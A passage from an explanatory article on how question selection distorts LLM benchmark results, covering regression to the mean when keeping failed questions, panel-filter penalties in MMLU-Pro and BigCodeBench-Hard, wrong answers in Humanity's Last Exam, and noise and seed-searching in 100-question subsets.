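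These results come from one model and three short rounds of training. They don't show that longer self-training, or methods that generate harder problems as they go, would fail to help a model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

### A single greedy answer as the filter

If the base model's results were perfectly repeatable, its chance of answering each question correctly would be 0 or 1, and regression to the mean would vanish. A researcher might therefore use greedy decoding to make the results repeatable when choosing questions. *Phantom Gains* tested this by giving the untrained model 200 MATH-500 problems twice. With up to 64 requests sent at once, 16 answers (8.0%) switched between right and wrong, compared with four (2.0%) when requests were sent one at a time. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.005), so batching caused most of the switches.

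It may also have caused the remaining 2%, because the team used a hosted service that could group its requests with other customers'. Sending requests more carefully can't remove that 2%.

Few MATH-500 problems switched between solved and failed because most of them are easy for the model. On 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, the untrained model's second greedy run solved 100 problems that the first had failed and failed 120 that the first had solved. The model solves about 55% of such problems on average, so it probably failed around 520 in the first run. If only those failures had been kept as the test set, the unchanged model would have scored about 19% on the second run.

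A base model that gets a question wrong with greedy decoding can also have a high solve rate on it when sampled repeatedly. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and found 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong with greedy decoding and the trained model got right. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model.

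| Attempts by the base model | Share of the 29 problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 8 | 78% |
| 16 | 91% |
| 32 | 97% |
| 64 | 100% |

The base model would solve about seven of the 29 problems that training had supposedly fixed if it were sampled once on each, and it solved all 29 when given more attempts. Du and colleagues conclude that training mainly made existing solutions more likely in this case. The evidence for this is good, but a sample of 29 is small enough that the base model could still be unable to solve up to about 10% of such problems. It can also reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning.

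The training may still have been useful, since raising a solve rate from 24% to near 100% would be valuable to anyone who uses the model. But the problems were selected partly on the basis of both models' results, so the base model's zero understates its solve rate and the trained model's 29 out of 29 overstates its own.

### Applying the filter in both directions

Choosing questions that one model failed favours the other model in the comparison, so a researcher can expose the bias by swapping which model's failures determine the questions. Yang (2026) did this in *What Outcome RL Buys* for 20 published models trained by reinforcement learning and the models they started from. Each model answered 300 physics problems eight times.

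Among the 18 smaller pairs, there were 128 cases in which the trained model solved a problem that its base model had answered wrongly all eight times, and 153 cases of the reverse. Reported alone, the 128 cases would look like new abilities. When Yang gave the models 24 more attempts, the trained models solved 23% of the problems their base models had failed, and the base models solved 27% of the problems the trained models had failed.

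Yang also followed up 121 problems that only the trained model had solved. The base model solved 87 of them within 56 more attempts. Another 22 were no longer wins for the trained model alone when both models answered again, and nine differed only in the form of the answer. That left three real wins for the trained model. A check of 23 more wins found two real ones, but it involved only reading the answers, with no new attempts.

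Yang's measure, called reach, includes this swap. It adds up the trained model's scores on problems the base model failed, subtracts the base model's scores on problems the trained model failed, and divides by the number of problems. Chance affects both totals about equally, so most of its effect cancels. Reach contributed at most 2.1 percentage points to accuracy on any of four physics and mathematics sets.

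That small figure depends partly on the definition. A problem counts as unsolved only if the base model finished all eight answers within its length limit and got them all wrong. Problems that the base model never solved but sometimes left unfinished account for between a tenth and a third of the accuracy gains, and Yang classes those gains as changes in behaviour. If these problems counted as unsolved, the reach of ProRL v2, a model with a short length limit, would rise to 6.7 points.

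### Scoring both models afresh

Selecting questions the base model failed is legitimate if those failures don't also count as its score. Defenders of this filter argue that failed questions are where improvement matters, and they are right that a question both models always solve can't reveal progress. The team behind the invented claim could keep its list of 46 failed questions unchanged and run both models on it again. If the old model now solves 15 and the new one 22, the estimated gain is seven questions, not the 22 it would be if the old model were scored at zero. With only 46 questions, each score has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the team should average several new runs and compare the models question by question.

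A researcher who already has several runs can use some to choose the problems and the rest to score the models. Yang used four of each model's eight answers to pick problems on which training had helped under a tight length limit, then scored the models on the other four. The trained models scored 68% and the base models 44%, so the gain also appeared in answers that weren't used to pick the problems. The base models reached 80% in a separate run with a much higher limit, which suggests that they had failed mostly because they hit the tight limit.

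The medium-difficulty problems in *Phantom Gains* show how much it can matter to measure the baseline in separate runs, even when the filter is mild. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B eight attempts at each of 10,999 problems, looked for solve rates between 25% and 75%, and kept the 1,163 closest to the middle. The model averaged 52.2% on these problems in the selection runs and 55.2% in a new evaluation with 128 attempts. Using the selection runs as the baseline would have inflated every training method's gain by about 3 points. For comparison, STaR's measured gain on these problems was 5.6 points. The researchers avoided the error by discarding the selection runs and measuring the baseline again.

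Fresh runs remove the effect of luck, but the comparison is still uneven. If two models solve opposite halves of a benchmark, and each gets the same results on every run, then the first model will always score 0% on the questions it failed, while the second scores 100%. On the questions the second model failed, the scores are reversed, even though neither model is better overall.

Training can make a model better at some problems and worse at others. After STaR training, the model could reliably solve 149 medium-difficulty problems that it had previously failed more often than not, about a third of all such problems. It also lost 106 of the roughly 710 that it used to solve. The frozen control typically gained 10 and lost 8, so most of the changes in both directions were real. A report covering only the previously failed problems would have counted the gains correctly but omitted the losses,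 which cancelled more than two thirds of them.

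## Questions kept because a panel of models failed them: MMLU-Pro and BigCodeBench-Hard

A team that tests its method on questions its own base model failed at least knows which model the selection disadvantages. Several published "hard" benchmarks instead select questions using the failures of a group of models that the benchmark's creators ran. A researcher who later uses such a benchmark may unknowingly compare a model from that group with one outside it.

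### Early filters

In 2022, Suzgun and colleagues cut BIG-Bench from 204 tasks to the 23 in BIG-Bench Hard. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), they dropped tasks with fewer than 103 examples, more than three subtasks, no human scores for comparison, or answers that a program couldn't mark by exact match or multiple choice. They also dropped every task on which the best reported model had beaten the average human rater.

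Choosing whole tasks limits the role of luck, because each task score averages at least a hundred answers. But the last rule guarantees that none of the models used in the selection beats the average rater on any of the 23 tasks. If a later model beats the average rater on ten of them, the older models' zero can't count as a measurement, because the selection required it. Some tasks also leave little room between the score from guessing and a good score. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) lists two tasks in which every question has only two options. The successor benchmark, *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), is designed to use tasks on which random guessing succeeds much less often.

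*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested how much the choice of filtering model matters. The researchers used each of 18 language models in turn as the "adversary" for four sets of language questions. The adversary converted each question into a list of numbers, and many simple classifiers predicted the answer from those numbers. The researchers dropped the question if enough of the predictions were correct. They then scored all 18 models on the remaining questions, averaging over three training runs and three filtering runs.

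On MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, where guessing gives about 33%. The models' ranking also changed from one adversary to the next. Noise could explain much of that change, because a few answers can move a model several places when all the scores lie within ten points of each other. Noise explains less well why models that shared a pretrained base with the adversary nearly always fell in the ranking and never rose.

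The filter also favoured questions that people disagree about. Five annotators labelled each MNLI example, and the stronger the adversary, the less the annotators agreed on the examples the filter kept. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether those examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest that a varied group of adversaries might spread the disadvantage more evenly, but expect that it would still select contentious examples.

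### Two benchmarks with voting rules

To build *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran a panel of eight models on the four-option questions of MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and dropped the 5,886 questions that more than four models answered correctly. They then added questions from other sources, raised the number of options to as many as ten, and had experts review the result, which has 12,032 questions.

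Four of the eight models were versions of Meta's Llama 2, and the others were Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and two versions of Yi-6B. A question that all four Llama models failed always passed the filter, because at most four models could then have solved it. If all four Llama models solved a question, it was removed if any other model also solved it.

BigCodeBench-Hard keeps 148 of the 1,140 programming tasks in BigCodeBench. According to Hugging Face's *Announcing BigCodeBench-Hard, and More* (2024), its creators first found 626 tasks that resemble real questions on the programming site Stack Overflow. From these, they kept tasks that need more than two software libraries, have a longer-than-average reference solution, and were solved by fewer than half of the models on the benchmark's leaderboard. The announcement uses "solve rate" to mean the share of models that solved a task, not the share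 of one model's attempts that succeeded. The leaderboard had 96 models, so each had far less influence on which tasks were kept than a model on MMLU-Pro's panel had.

### What one vote does to a model's score

Suppose four models, A, B, C and D, form a panel, and the benchmark keeps a question if fewer than half of them (one or none) solve it. Model U is not on the panel but could have been chosen in place of A.

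| Question | How many of B, C and D solve it | A | U | Stays if A votes | Stays if U votes instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | right | wrong | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0 | wrong | right | yes | yes |
| 3 | 1 | wrong | right | yes | no |
| 4 | 1 | right | wrong | no | yes |
| 5 | 2 | right | right | no | no |

A and U each solve three of the five questions. If A votes, the benchmark keeps questions 1, 2 and 3, on which A scores 33% and U scores 67%. If U votes instead, it keeps questions 1, 2 and 4, on which A scores 67% and U scores 33%.

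A's vote matters only when exactly one of the other three models solves a question. The question then stays in the test if A fails it and is removed if A solves it.

Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that the same holds for any panel, any threshold and any set of questions. Let N be the number of questions the benchmark keeps when A votes, e the number it keeps only when A votes, and l the number it keeps only when U votes. If A scores s on the set chosen with U's vote, then A's own vote lowers its score by

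[e × s + l × (1 − s)] / N

In the example, this is (1 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3)/3, or one third. No term can be negative, so a model's own vote can only lower its score or leave it unchanged.

The proof assumes that the same answers are used to select the questions and to score the model. If A answered the questions again, regression to the mean would reduce the penalty, but some would remain if A reliably fails the questions that were kept because of its wrong answers.

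### The size of the penalty

To measure the penalty, Li applied each benchmark's voting rule to stored results for many models, using 100 random panels of each size. Li replaced each tested panel member with an outside model and recorded how much the tested member's score rose on the newly selected questions. As a control, Li had the same outside model replace a different member instead, and subtracted the resulting change in the tested member's score.

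| Benchmark | Models on the panel | Average loss for a member |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 8 | 4.07 points |
| BigCodeBench | 96 | 0.39 points |
| MMLU | 8 | 6.48 points |
| MMLU | 64 | 1.03 points |

As the panel grew, the loss fell almost in proportion on BigCodeBench but more slowly on MMLU. Larger random panels also contained more models from the same family, and the votes of a model's relatives add to its disadvantage. When Li replaced both a model and all its relatives on the MMLU panel, the loss at 64 models was about 1.7 points.

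BigCodeBench poses each task in two formats, a detailed description inside the code ("Complete") and a short plain-language request ("Instruct"), so Li could select tasks using a model's answers in one format and score it on the other. Models in panels of eight lost 4.05 points on the Complete answers used to select the tasks, but only 1.24 on their Instruct answers. About a third of the penalty therefore reflects tasks that the model tends to fail in either format. The rest depends on luck or on the original prompt. Rerunning an old model with the original prompt would remove only the luck, so it might recover fewer points than the format change suggests.

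A panel can also disadvantage models that were not on it. For each of seven model families, Li compared eight-model panels that included four models from the family with panels that included only one. On tasks selected using the panels with four, the family's other models scored 0.66 points lower relative to models from unaffected families. The 95% interval is 0.51 to 0.80 points, below the one-point threshold Li had set in advance for a material effect. Li detected the disadvantage in every family except Mistral.

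### Changes in the order of models

These experiments use random panels. Li also checked MMLU-Pro itself by matching its questions by text with the original MMLU, and found that it had kept 6,580 of the 14,042 questions. Five of the eight models used to filter the questions have stored MMLU results. On the kept questions, these five lost an average of 1.68 points more than systems of similar overall accuracy. Llama-2-13B lost 5.4 points more, while Yi-6B did about a point better than expected. On MMLU-Pro's own questions, which have added options, the filter models' average loss was 1.57 points, but about 14% of the same-sized groups of reference systems that Li checked lost at least as much.

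Lower scores for some models don't necessarily change which of two models is ahead. Li counted the pairs of models whose order on the retained questions differed from their order on all questions, then compared that count with the range from random subsets of the same size. A reversal is established if, after adjusting for the number of pairs, the difference between the two models is statistically clear in both sets but in opposite directions.

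| Systems compared | Pairs | Changed order | Range from random subsets | Established reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU: five filter models and 70 systems not derived from them | 2,775 | 261 | 16–39 | 0 |
| MMLU: those of the 75 that score at least 30% on the retained questions | 595 | 7 | 1–8 | 0 |
| MMLU: the 75 and 79 descendants of filter models | 11,781 | 909 | not computed | 36 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 11,628 | 935 | 615–975 | 0 |

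The 261 changes are weak evidence against the filter, because among systems that scored clearly above guessing, the number of changes was what random subsets would produce. Of the 70 systems not derived from the filter models, 31 scored below 40% on MMLU as a whole. On the retained questions, those 31 scored between 24% and 27%, where guessing gives 25%, so their order there was largely luck.

In all 36 established reversals, the system that fell behind was descended from Llama-2-7B or Llama-2-13B, the family with half the panel's votes. Greater difficulty alone doesn't seem to account for this. Li drew further random subsets that matched the retained questions in subject, estimated difficulty and correct answer letter. Of 770 pairs of a Llama-2-7B descendant and an unrelated system, 315 changed order on the retained questions, compared with 34 to 44 on the matched subsets. But the matched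 subsets were still slightly easier, and MMLU-Pro's release doesn't show which questions the filter removed and which the experts removed. Li therefore does not attribute the extra changes in order to the panel.

Li counted no more changes in model order on BigCodeBench-Hard than random sets of 148 tasks would give. Li also established no reversal on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks people selected. According to the BigCodeBench-Hard announcement, the order may have changed because models such as GPT-4o are overfitted to the easy tasks. Li's count doesn't rule this out, but random selection of tasks would be enough to explain the changes. The subset also ranks four models in the same order as a private coding test, according to the announcement, but a random order would match one time in 24.

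The lack of established reversals is only weak evidence that none exist. With 148 tasks, one score has a standard error of nearly 4 points, and an interval strict enough for 11,628 pairs would miss most differences below about 15 points. Li describes all the analyses of model-based filters as exploratory. They use one stored run per model and prompt format and identify families by name. The panel experiments also use random panels, while real benchmark creators choose theirs.

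### The effect on a reported gain

A filter that lowers an old model's score makes its successor's improvement look larger. Suppose the old model in the invented claim, which scored 54%, was one of eight models used to choose the 100 questions, and the team scored it on the same answers used to choose them. At BigCodeBench's average penalty, the old model would have scored about 58% if its own answers had not affected the selection, so more than half of the seven-point gain would come from the filter. With a panel of 96 models, the same correction would be less than half a point.

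If the new model is a further-trained version of the old one, it may share some of the old model's weaknesses and so some of its disadvantage on these questions. Its gain over the old model would then be less inflated, but a comparison with an unrelated model would be unfair to both the old model and the new one.

The BigCodeBench-Hard announcement reports that after an upgrade in June 2024, DeepSeek-V2-Chat rose from 15.5% to 32.4% on the Complete tasks, or from 23 solved tasks to 48. Even if the old version had been on the panel whose failures selected the tasks, the resulting loss of about 0.4 points could explain very little of the 16.9-point rise. On the Instruct tasks, the model's score rose from 21.6% to 25.0%, a gain of only five tasks, or about one standard error.

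Dropping easy questions can also widen the gap between two models that had no part in the filter. GPT-4o led GPT-4-Turbo by about 1 point on MMLU and by 9 on MMLU-Pro, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the new test separates models better. The wider gap can help rank strong models, but it is specific to one mixture of questions. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains how the same two models can be nearly tied on one mixture of difficulties and clearly separated on another. MMLU-Pro's extra answer options and new questions also contribute to the gap.

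### Humanity's Last Exam and wrong official answers

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, written by nearly 1,000 experts. Before any human review, several leading models tried each submitted question. A short-answer question went forward only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions, which people with graduate degrees then reviewed in two rounds. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes for the best questions.

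GPT-4o still answered 2.7% of the selected questions correctly on the finished exam, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 4.1%. Phan and colleagues attribute such scores to randomness in the models' answers and warn that small rises near zero are not strong evidence of progress. Multiple-choice questions make up 24% of the exam and have at least five options each, so guessing on those alone could give a total score of up to 4.8%. With 2,500 questions, a score of 4% has a standard error of 0.4 points, so a rise from 2.7% to 4.1% could be statistically significant even if both models were guessing and only the weaker one had helped to filter the questions.

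Like the filter behind *MATH-Beyond*, this one tends to keep questions with wrong official answers. Suppose each of the 70,000 attempts was a separate question and 3% of the questions had a wrong official answer. If nearly all of those got through the filter, they would make up about 2,100 of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, or 16%. The reviewers would have to find most of them to bring the share back down to 3%.

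Later reviews found that many errors remained in Humanity's Last Exam. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites that estimate and reports a check of the whole exam, which used outside experts, repeated attempts by leading models and a final decision by the team's own experts. The team accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

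Some of the revised questions had errors only in the wording or the worked explanation, not in the answer. About half of the questions that failed the first check had valid official answers. The official answer was wrong for 37% of those in mathematics and 38% of those in biology and medicine. The reviewers couldn't decide about most of those in physics, engineering and the humanities.

Zhai and colleagues tested eight models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections, averaging five runs, though their results table covers only seven. On questions whose wording or answer they had revised, GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52% and Grok 4.1 from 8% to 43%. All seven models scored higher on these questions than on the corrected exam as a whole, where Grok 4.1 reached only 29%. This suggests that many of the revised questions were never especially hard and had passed the filter because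 the official answer was wrong. Some of the rise may be circular, however, because the reviewers used models' answers as supporting evidence, and any correction that follows the models' consensus will raise the models' scores.

On the full exam, scores rose by about 8 to 11 points. The models stayed in nearly the same order, but the gaps between them changed. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2, for example, shrank from 7 points to about 5.

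### What a release should disclose about its filter

Li recommends that the creators of a filtered benchmark name the models on the panel and their families, state the exact filtering rule and how it treats ties, and publish each model's result on every question. Anyone who compares models on the benchmark should report whether either model, or one from the same family, was on the panel, and whether the scored answers are the same ones used to filter the questions. MMLU-Pro's paper names its eight models and its threshold, but the models' results on individual questions aren't available. For BigCodeBench, a public table lists which tasks each model solved.

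A reader who has each panel model's votes can remove the two models being compared from the panel, reapply the filtering rule to the full benchmark, and score both models on the questions it keeps. This removes the penalty for the two models' own votes but not any disadvantage from their relatives' votes. Removing the relatives too would fix that, but for a Llama 2 model on MMLU-Pro it would leave only four of the eight voters. The new set would also keep any questions with wrong official answers that the remaining models failed to match, so someone still has to check the answers independently.

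## One hundred questions drawn to save money

Researchers who can't afford to run a whole benchmark often draw about 100 of its questions. A random draw doesn't select questions based on any model's failures, so it avoids the penalties of a panel filter. But the sample still depends on chance, and a team that dislikes its first sample can draw another.

### Two ways to draw a subset

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Chaos to Order*, introduced Atomic Reasoner, which guides a model through small steps such as collecting premises and checking hypotheses. They compared it with seven other ways of prompting the same models on five benchmarks. To limit the cost, they cut each benchmark to about 100 questions, mostly at random, and averaged three runs. They argue that the comparison is fair because every method answers the same questions, and they encourage other researchers to use these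 subsets.

In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) tested a way of teaching a model new facts without damaging its general abilities. They measured the damage on subsets of five benchmarks. For four of them, they ran a fixed label and each question's identifier through a hash function, which always turns the same text into the same random-looking number. They kept the questions with the lowest numbers: 20 from each of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, five from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, ten from each of 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks and 64 of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval+. For IFEval, which tests instruction following, they took the first 120 questions in the file.

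The hash doesn't depend on any model's answers, and anyone can repeat the draw. But changing the label changes the questions, just as changing a subset seed would, and publishing the label doesn't show how many others a team tried. Taking the first 120 questions leaves less room for choice, but they are representative only if the file's order is unrelated to the questions' content.

Drawing the same number of questions from each subject, a form of stratified sampling, guarantees that every subject appears. It also gives small subjects as much weight as large ones, so the average can differ from accuracy on the full benchmark even when the sampled questions are representative of their subjects. Shi and colleagues state that their accuracies refer to the subsets.

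### The same questions for every method

Liu and colleagues are right that testing every method on the same subset prevents one from getting easier questions than another. It also cancels much of the data noise, as in any paired comparison. But the questions drawn can still suit one method better than the others.

Atomic Reasoner's results on ZebraGrid, a set of logic puzzles, show how much the mix of questions can matter. With the model GLM-4-FlashX, it beat ordinary step-by-step prompting by 1.4 points on easy puzzles, 24.6 points on hard ones, and 15.4 points overall. Its lead would have been about 13 points on a set with equal numbers of easy and hard puzzles, and about 20 on a set with 80% hard puzzles, even though both methods would have answered the same questions in each set.

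Chance can have a similar effect when the methods are equally good. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, of which only the new method solves 1,150 and only the old method solves another 1,150. The methods agree on the rest, so their full scores are equal. A random draw of 100 contains about 23 questions on which they differ, but these rarely split evenly. If d is the share of questions on which the methods differ and n the number drawn, the measured gain has a standard deviation of

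√(d/n) = √(0.23/100) = 4.8 points

The new method would show the seven-point gain in the invented claim if the 100 questions drawn included 15 that only it answered correctly and 8 that only the old method did.

With GPT-4o-mini, Atomic Reasoner led its best rival by 9.8 points on BIG-Bench Hard, 2.1 on ZebraGrid and 1.4 on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems. The first lead is about 2.1 times the standard error of one score on 100 questions, and the other two are each less than half that standard error. Averaging three runs makes the evidence somewhat stronger than this rough test suggests, but the two small leads could easily be due to which questions were drawn.

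Shi and colleagues compared the methods with a paired bootstrap. Their overall score is the gain in new facts minus the average loss on the general benchmarks. InstructReplay ranked first in all six settings, but the ranking alone doesn't show how certain its lead was. After correction for multiple comparisons, the intervals included zero in 5 of its 42 comparisons with other methods.

Small subsets also inflate the average loss, because the formula counts a decline on a benchmark but treats an improvement as zero. Lucky and unlucky results therefore don't cancel. Even if the trained model were exactly as good as the original, the expected loss would be 0.4 standard deviations per benchmark, or about 1.7 points on average for these subset sizes if 23% of answers changed. Much of InstructReplay's reported loss of 2.4 points could be noise, but noise could not explain much of the 28.1 points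 lost in ordinary fine-tuning.

### Searching over subset seeds

A team can produce an apparent gain from this noise by trying several draws and reporting the best, which is sometimes called subset hacking. With 20 independent draws, the largest gain averages 1.87 standard deviations above the true gain, so two equally good methods would appear to differ by 9 points.

| Subset seeds tried | Best gain, very large benchmark | Best gain, 500-question benchmark |
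|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 5 | 5.6 points | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 7.4 points | 6.6 points |
| 20 | 9.0 points | 8.0 points |
| 100 | 12.0 points | 10.8 points |

The gains are smaller for the 500-question benchmark because each draw contains a fifth of the questions, so its result can't differ as much from the full result. The usual significance test does little to rule out misleading gains. Among 20 draws, there is roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one favours the new method with p below 0.05 on the exact McNemar test.

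Searching over seeds is easy for a team that has already run both methods on the full benchmark, since a short program can recalculate the gain for thousands of seeds. A team that runs only the sampled questions to save money would need to run 2,000 questions per method to try 20 draws. Averaging the results of those draws would reduce the standard error of the gain from 4.8 points to 1.1. The team could also search unintentionally, by deciding after a disappointing result that its first 100 questions were unrepresentative and drawing again.

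### Choosing questions to predict the full score

Choosing 100 questions carefully may give a better estimate of a model's full score than drawing them at random. In benchmark prediction, researchers find patterns in the results of models that have answered every question, then use those patterns to estimate a new model's full score from its answers to a small subset. The 2024 paper *tinyBenchmarks* reported an average error below 2 percentage points with 100 selected MMLU questions. For a model with 70% accuracy, the score on 100 random questions would differ from the full score by about 3.7 points on average.

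Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks. Most did worse than a simple alternative that draws questions at random and fits a regression to predict the missing answers from the sampled ones. Most of the benefit seems to come from the prediction step, which a team can use without hand-picking any questions.

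All the methods worked best when the new model resembled the earlier ones. When the new model was more accurate than any earlier one, none of the existing methods consistently beat the plain average of a random sample. The methods rely on patterns in which questions older models got right and wrong, and a stronger model may succeed on different questions. A new training or prompting method can cause the same problem if it changes which questions a model solves.

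Zhang and colleagues did improve on the plain average with a method based on augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW). For a random sample, the basic idea is

estimated score = average prediction for all questions + average of (actual − predicted) on the sampled questions

If the regression predicts 70% for the whole benchmark and 68% for the sampled questions, but the model gets 75% of the sample right, the estimate is 70 + (75 − 68) = 77%. Adding the difference corrects predictions that are too low or too high overall. The improvement was consistent but modest.

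A later comparison supports both findings. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) fitted its methods on the weaker half of a group of models and tested them on the top 30%. On one measure, AIPW had an error of 3.6 and the plain random average had an error of 3.8, compared with 11.2 to 12.2 for five methods that select questions. The uncertainty intervals for AIPW and the random average overlapped on all four measures.

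Researchers can also select questions without any earlier model results. In *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026) converted each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and linked questions whose numbers were close. They then looked for the largest set in which no two questions were linked, to cover each kind of question without near-duplicates. They tried 2,558 versions of this procedure on four benchmarks, using stored scores for 66 models.

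Mild versions removed 64% to 82% of the questions and kept the ranking of models close to the original, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. But random subsets of the same size matched the original ranking slightly better on average. Questions with similar wording or subject matter apparently aren't interchangeable, because models may solve one and miss the other.

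The graph method spread questions more evenly across subjects than 92% to 99% of random subsets. It also gave a similar ranking when the researchers changed the search seed, which makes the subset easy to reproduce. But some of the more aggressive versions ranked models quite differently from the full benchmark. Even a correlation of 0.98 across 66 models is weak evidence of whether one method beats another by two points.

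### Committing to the draw in advance

A team can rule out a search by preregistering its draw, which means publishing the seed and the selection rule before it sees any results. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, did something close to this when they compared their company's product with language models that answered questions directly. They used LegalBench, a collection of 162 legal-reasoning tasks. The product uses a language model to extract facts from a case and a conventional program to apply the legal rules.

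They first chose three tasks that suited the product because each combined several legal conditions. To check for selection bias, they then drew six more at random, two with seed 42 and four with seed 43. They recorded these choices before reading the task descriptions.

| Compared with | Lead on 3 chosen tasks (99 cases) | Lead on 6 random tasks (850 cases) | p for the random tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
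| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.2 points | 0.9 points | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1 points | 1.5 points | 0.053 |

The product looked far better on the chosen tasks than on the random ones. Simpson and colleagues put the margins on the random tasks at 1 to 3 points, but results on individual tasks range from 1.8 points behind to 7.1 ahead. They attribute the difference between the chosen and random tasks to task structure, since most of the random ones involve a single condition. That is plausible, and it would make the product useful for some kinds of legal work, but it doesn't support claiming a similar lead on legal reasoning in general.

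Across all nine tasks, the product's lead over Sonnet is significant (p < 0.001). Simpson and colleagues point out that the random tasks supply 850 of the 949 cases but only 8 of the product's 29 net wins over Sonnet. The other 21 come from the three chosen tasks.

The recorded draw also helped the team correct a mistake. Earlier versions of the paper counted one randomly drawn task as a chosen one, and the current version recalculates the random-only results from the documented list. The team has published a dated marker in a public code repository for a further draw of two tasks with seed 44, but has not yet run the test. A public record like this is better evidence than a team's own statement that it chose the seed before running the test.

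Committing to the questions doesn't guarantee a fair baseline. On the six random tasks, the product led GPT-5.4 by 35 points, but much of that lead came from the prompt. On one task, GPT-5.4 scored 53.9% with worked examples in the prompt and 92.9% without them.

### Comparing the subset with simulated draws

If a team has a model's results on every question, it can check whether a subset is unusual by simulating many other draws. Selch, Hou and colleagues (2025) did this in *PRISMM-Bench* when they compared people with models. Their benchmark contains 384 contradictions that peer reviewers found in scientific papers, such as a figure that disagrees with the text. Eight researchers each answered ten randomly drawn questions, five with only the relevant excerpts and five with the whole paper.

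Two models scored higher on these questions than on the full benchmark, so Selch and colleagues simulated 100 random draws of 40 questions and compared the results, shown here in per cent.

| Model and material | Study questions | Average simulated draw | 75th percentile of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 38B, excerpts | 71.1 | 58.6 | 65.0 |
| InternVL3.5 38B, whole paper | 40.5 | 30.6 | 35.0 |
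| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, excerpts | 65.8 | 50.5 | 55.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, whole paper | 48.6 | 35.9 | 40.0 |

Selch and colleagues conclude that the question set was among the easiest quarter of draws for these models, as can happen with small samples. This conclusion understates how unusual some of the results are. For Qwen with excerpts, the study score is about two standard deviations above the average, and a score that high would occur in roughly one draw in fifty. Reporting the subset's exact rank among the simulated draws would have shown this.

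The average of many simulated draws should also nearly equal the full benchmark score, so comparing the two is a quick test of the simulation. Qwen's two figures for excerpts are close, at 50.5% and 49.7%. InternVL's simulated average is 58.6%, but its full score is 54.4%. That gap is too large for 100 draws from the same answers, so the simulation probably used a different set of answers for InternVL.

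People scored 77.5% with excerpts and 65.0% with whole papers. Selch and colleagues argue that a typical draw would have shown an even larger human lead, because these questions were unusually easy for the models. But the questions may have been unusually easy for people too, and the simulation can't test this because nobody has human answers to the other questions.

Likewise, to find out whether a subset favours a new method over an old one, a team needs both methods' results on the full benchmark, and it should then report those instead. Simulating draws with older models before a study is still useful, because it shows how much the gap between two similar models varies between draws of 100 questions.

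### Reporting the full set or several draws

Selch and colleagues did use the full benchmark to check another result. Models often picked the right answer without seeing any part of the paper, apparently by exploiting the wording of the options. The researchers rewrote the options in a uniform data format and measured how far accuracy without the paper fell.

| Model | Fall on the study questions | Fall on all 384 questions |
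|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 8B | 20.9 points | 17.0 points |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 28.4 points | 26.6 points |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 9.0 points | 13.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.8 points | 23.4 points |

The fall appears for all four models on both sets, so whether it occurs doesn't depend on which questions were drawn, but its size does. The smaller set overstated Gemini's fall by more than 9 points.

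When the full benchmark costs too much, a team can report several draws fixed in advance. Five non-overlapping draws of 100 questions would reduce the standard error of the gain from 4.8 points to 2.1. One draw of 500 would be just as precise, but publishing the five results separately shows readers how much the gain can vary from draw to draw. This works only if the team reports all five.

New questions are usually a better use of money than repeated runs on the same ones. Liu and colleagues paid for about 300 answers per method on each benchmark, three to each question. Let D be the part of the gain's variance due to data noise and P the part due to prediction noise. The two ways of spending 300 answers then give

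- 100 questions, three runs each: variance = (D + P/3)/100
- 300 questions, one run each: variance = (D + P)/300 = (D/3 + P/3)/100

Running a model once on 300 questions never gives a larger variance than running it three times on 100. If the variance per question is 0.23, half from differences between questions and half from variation between runs, the standard error is 3.9 points with three runs on 100 questions and 2.8 points with one run on 300. Repeated runs make more sense for a test such as AIME, where new questions are scarce.

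## Five hundred software tasks and the top of a leaderboard: SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 software-repair tasks, compared with 100 in a typical random subset, and people rather than models judged which tasks were fit to keep. But neighbouring entries at the top of its public leaderboard often differ by a single task, which is far too small a difference to show which entry is better.

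### How people chose the tasks

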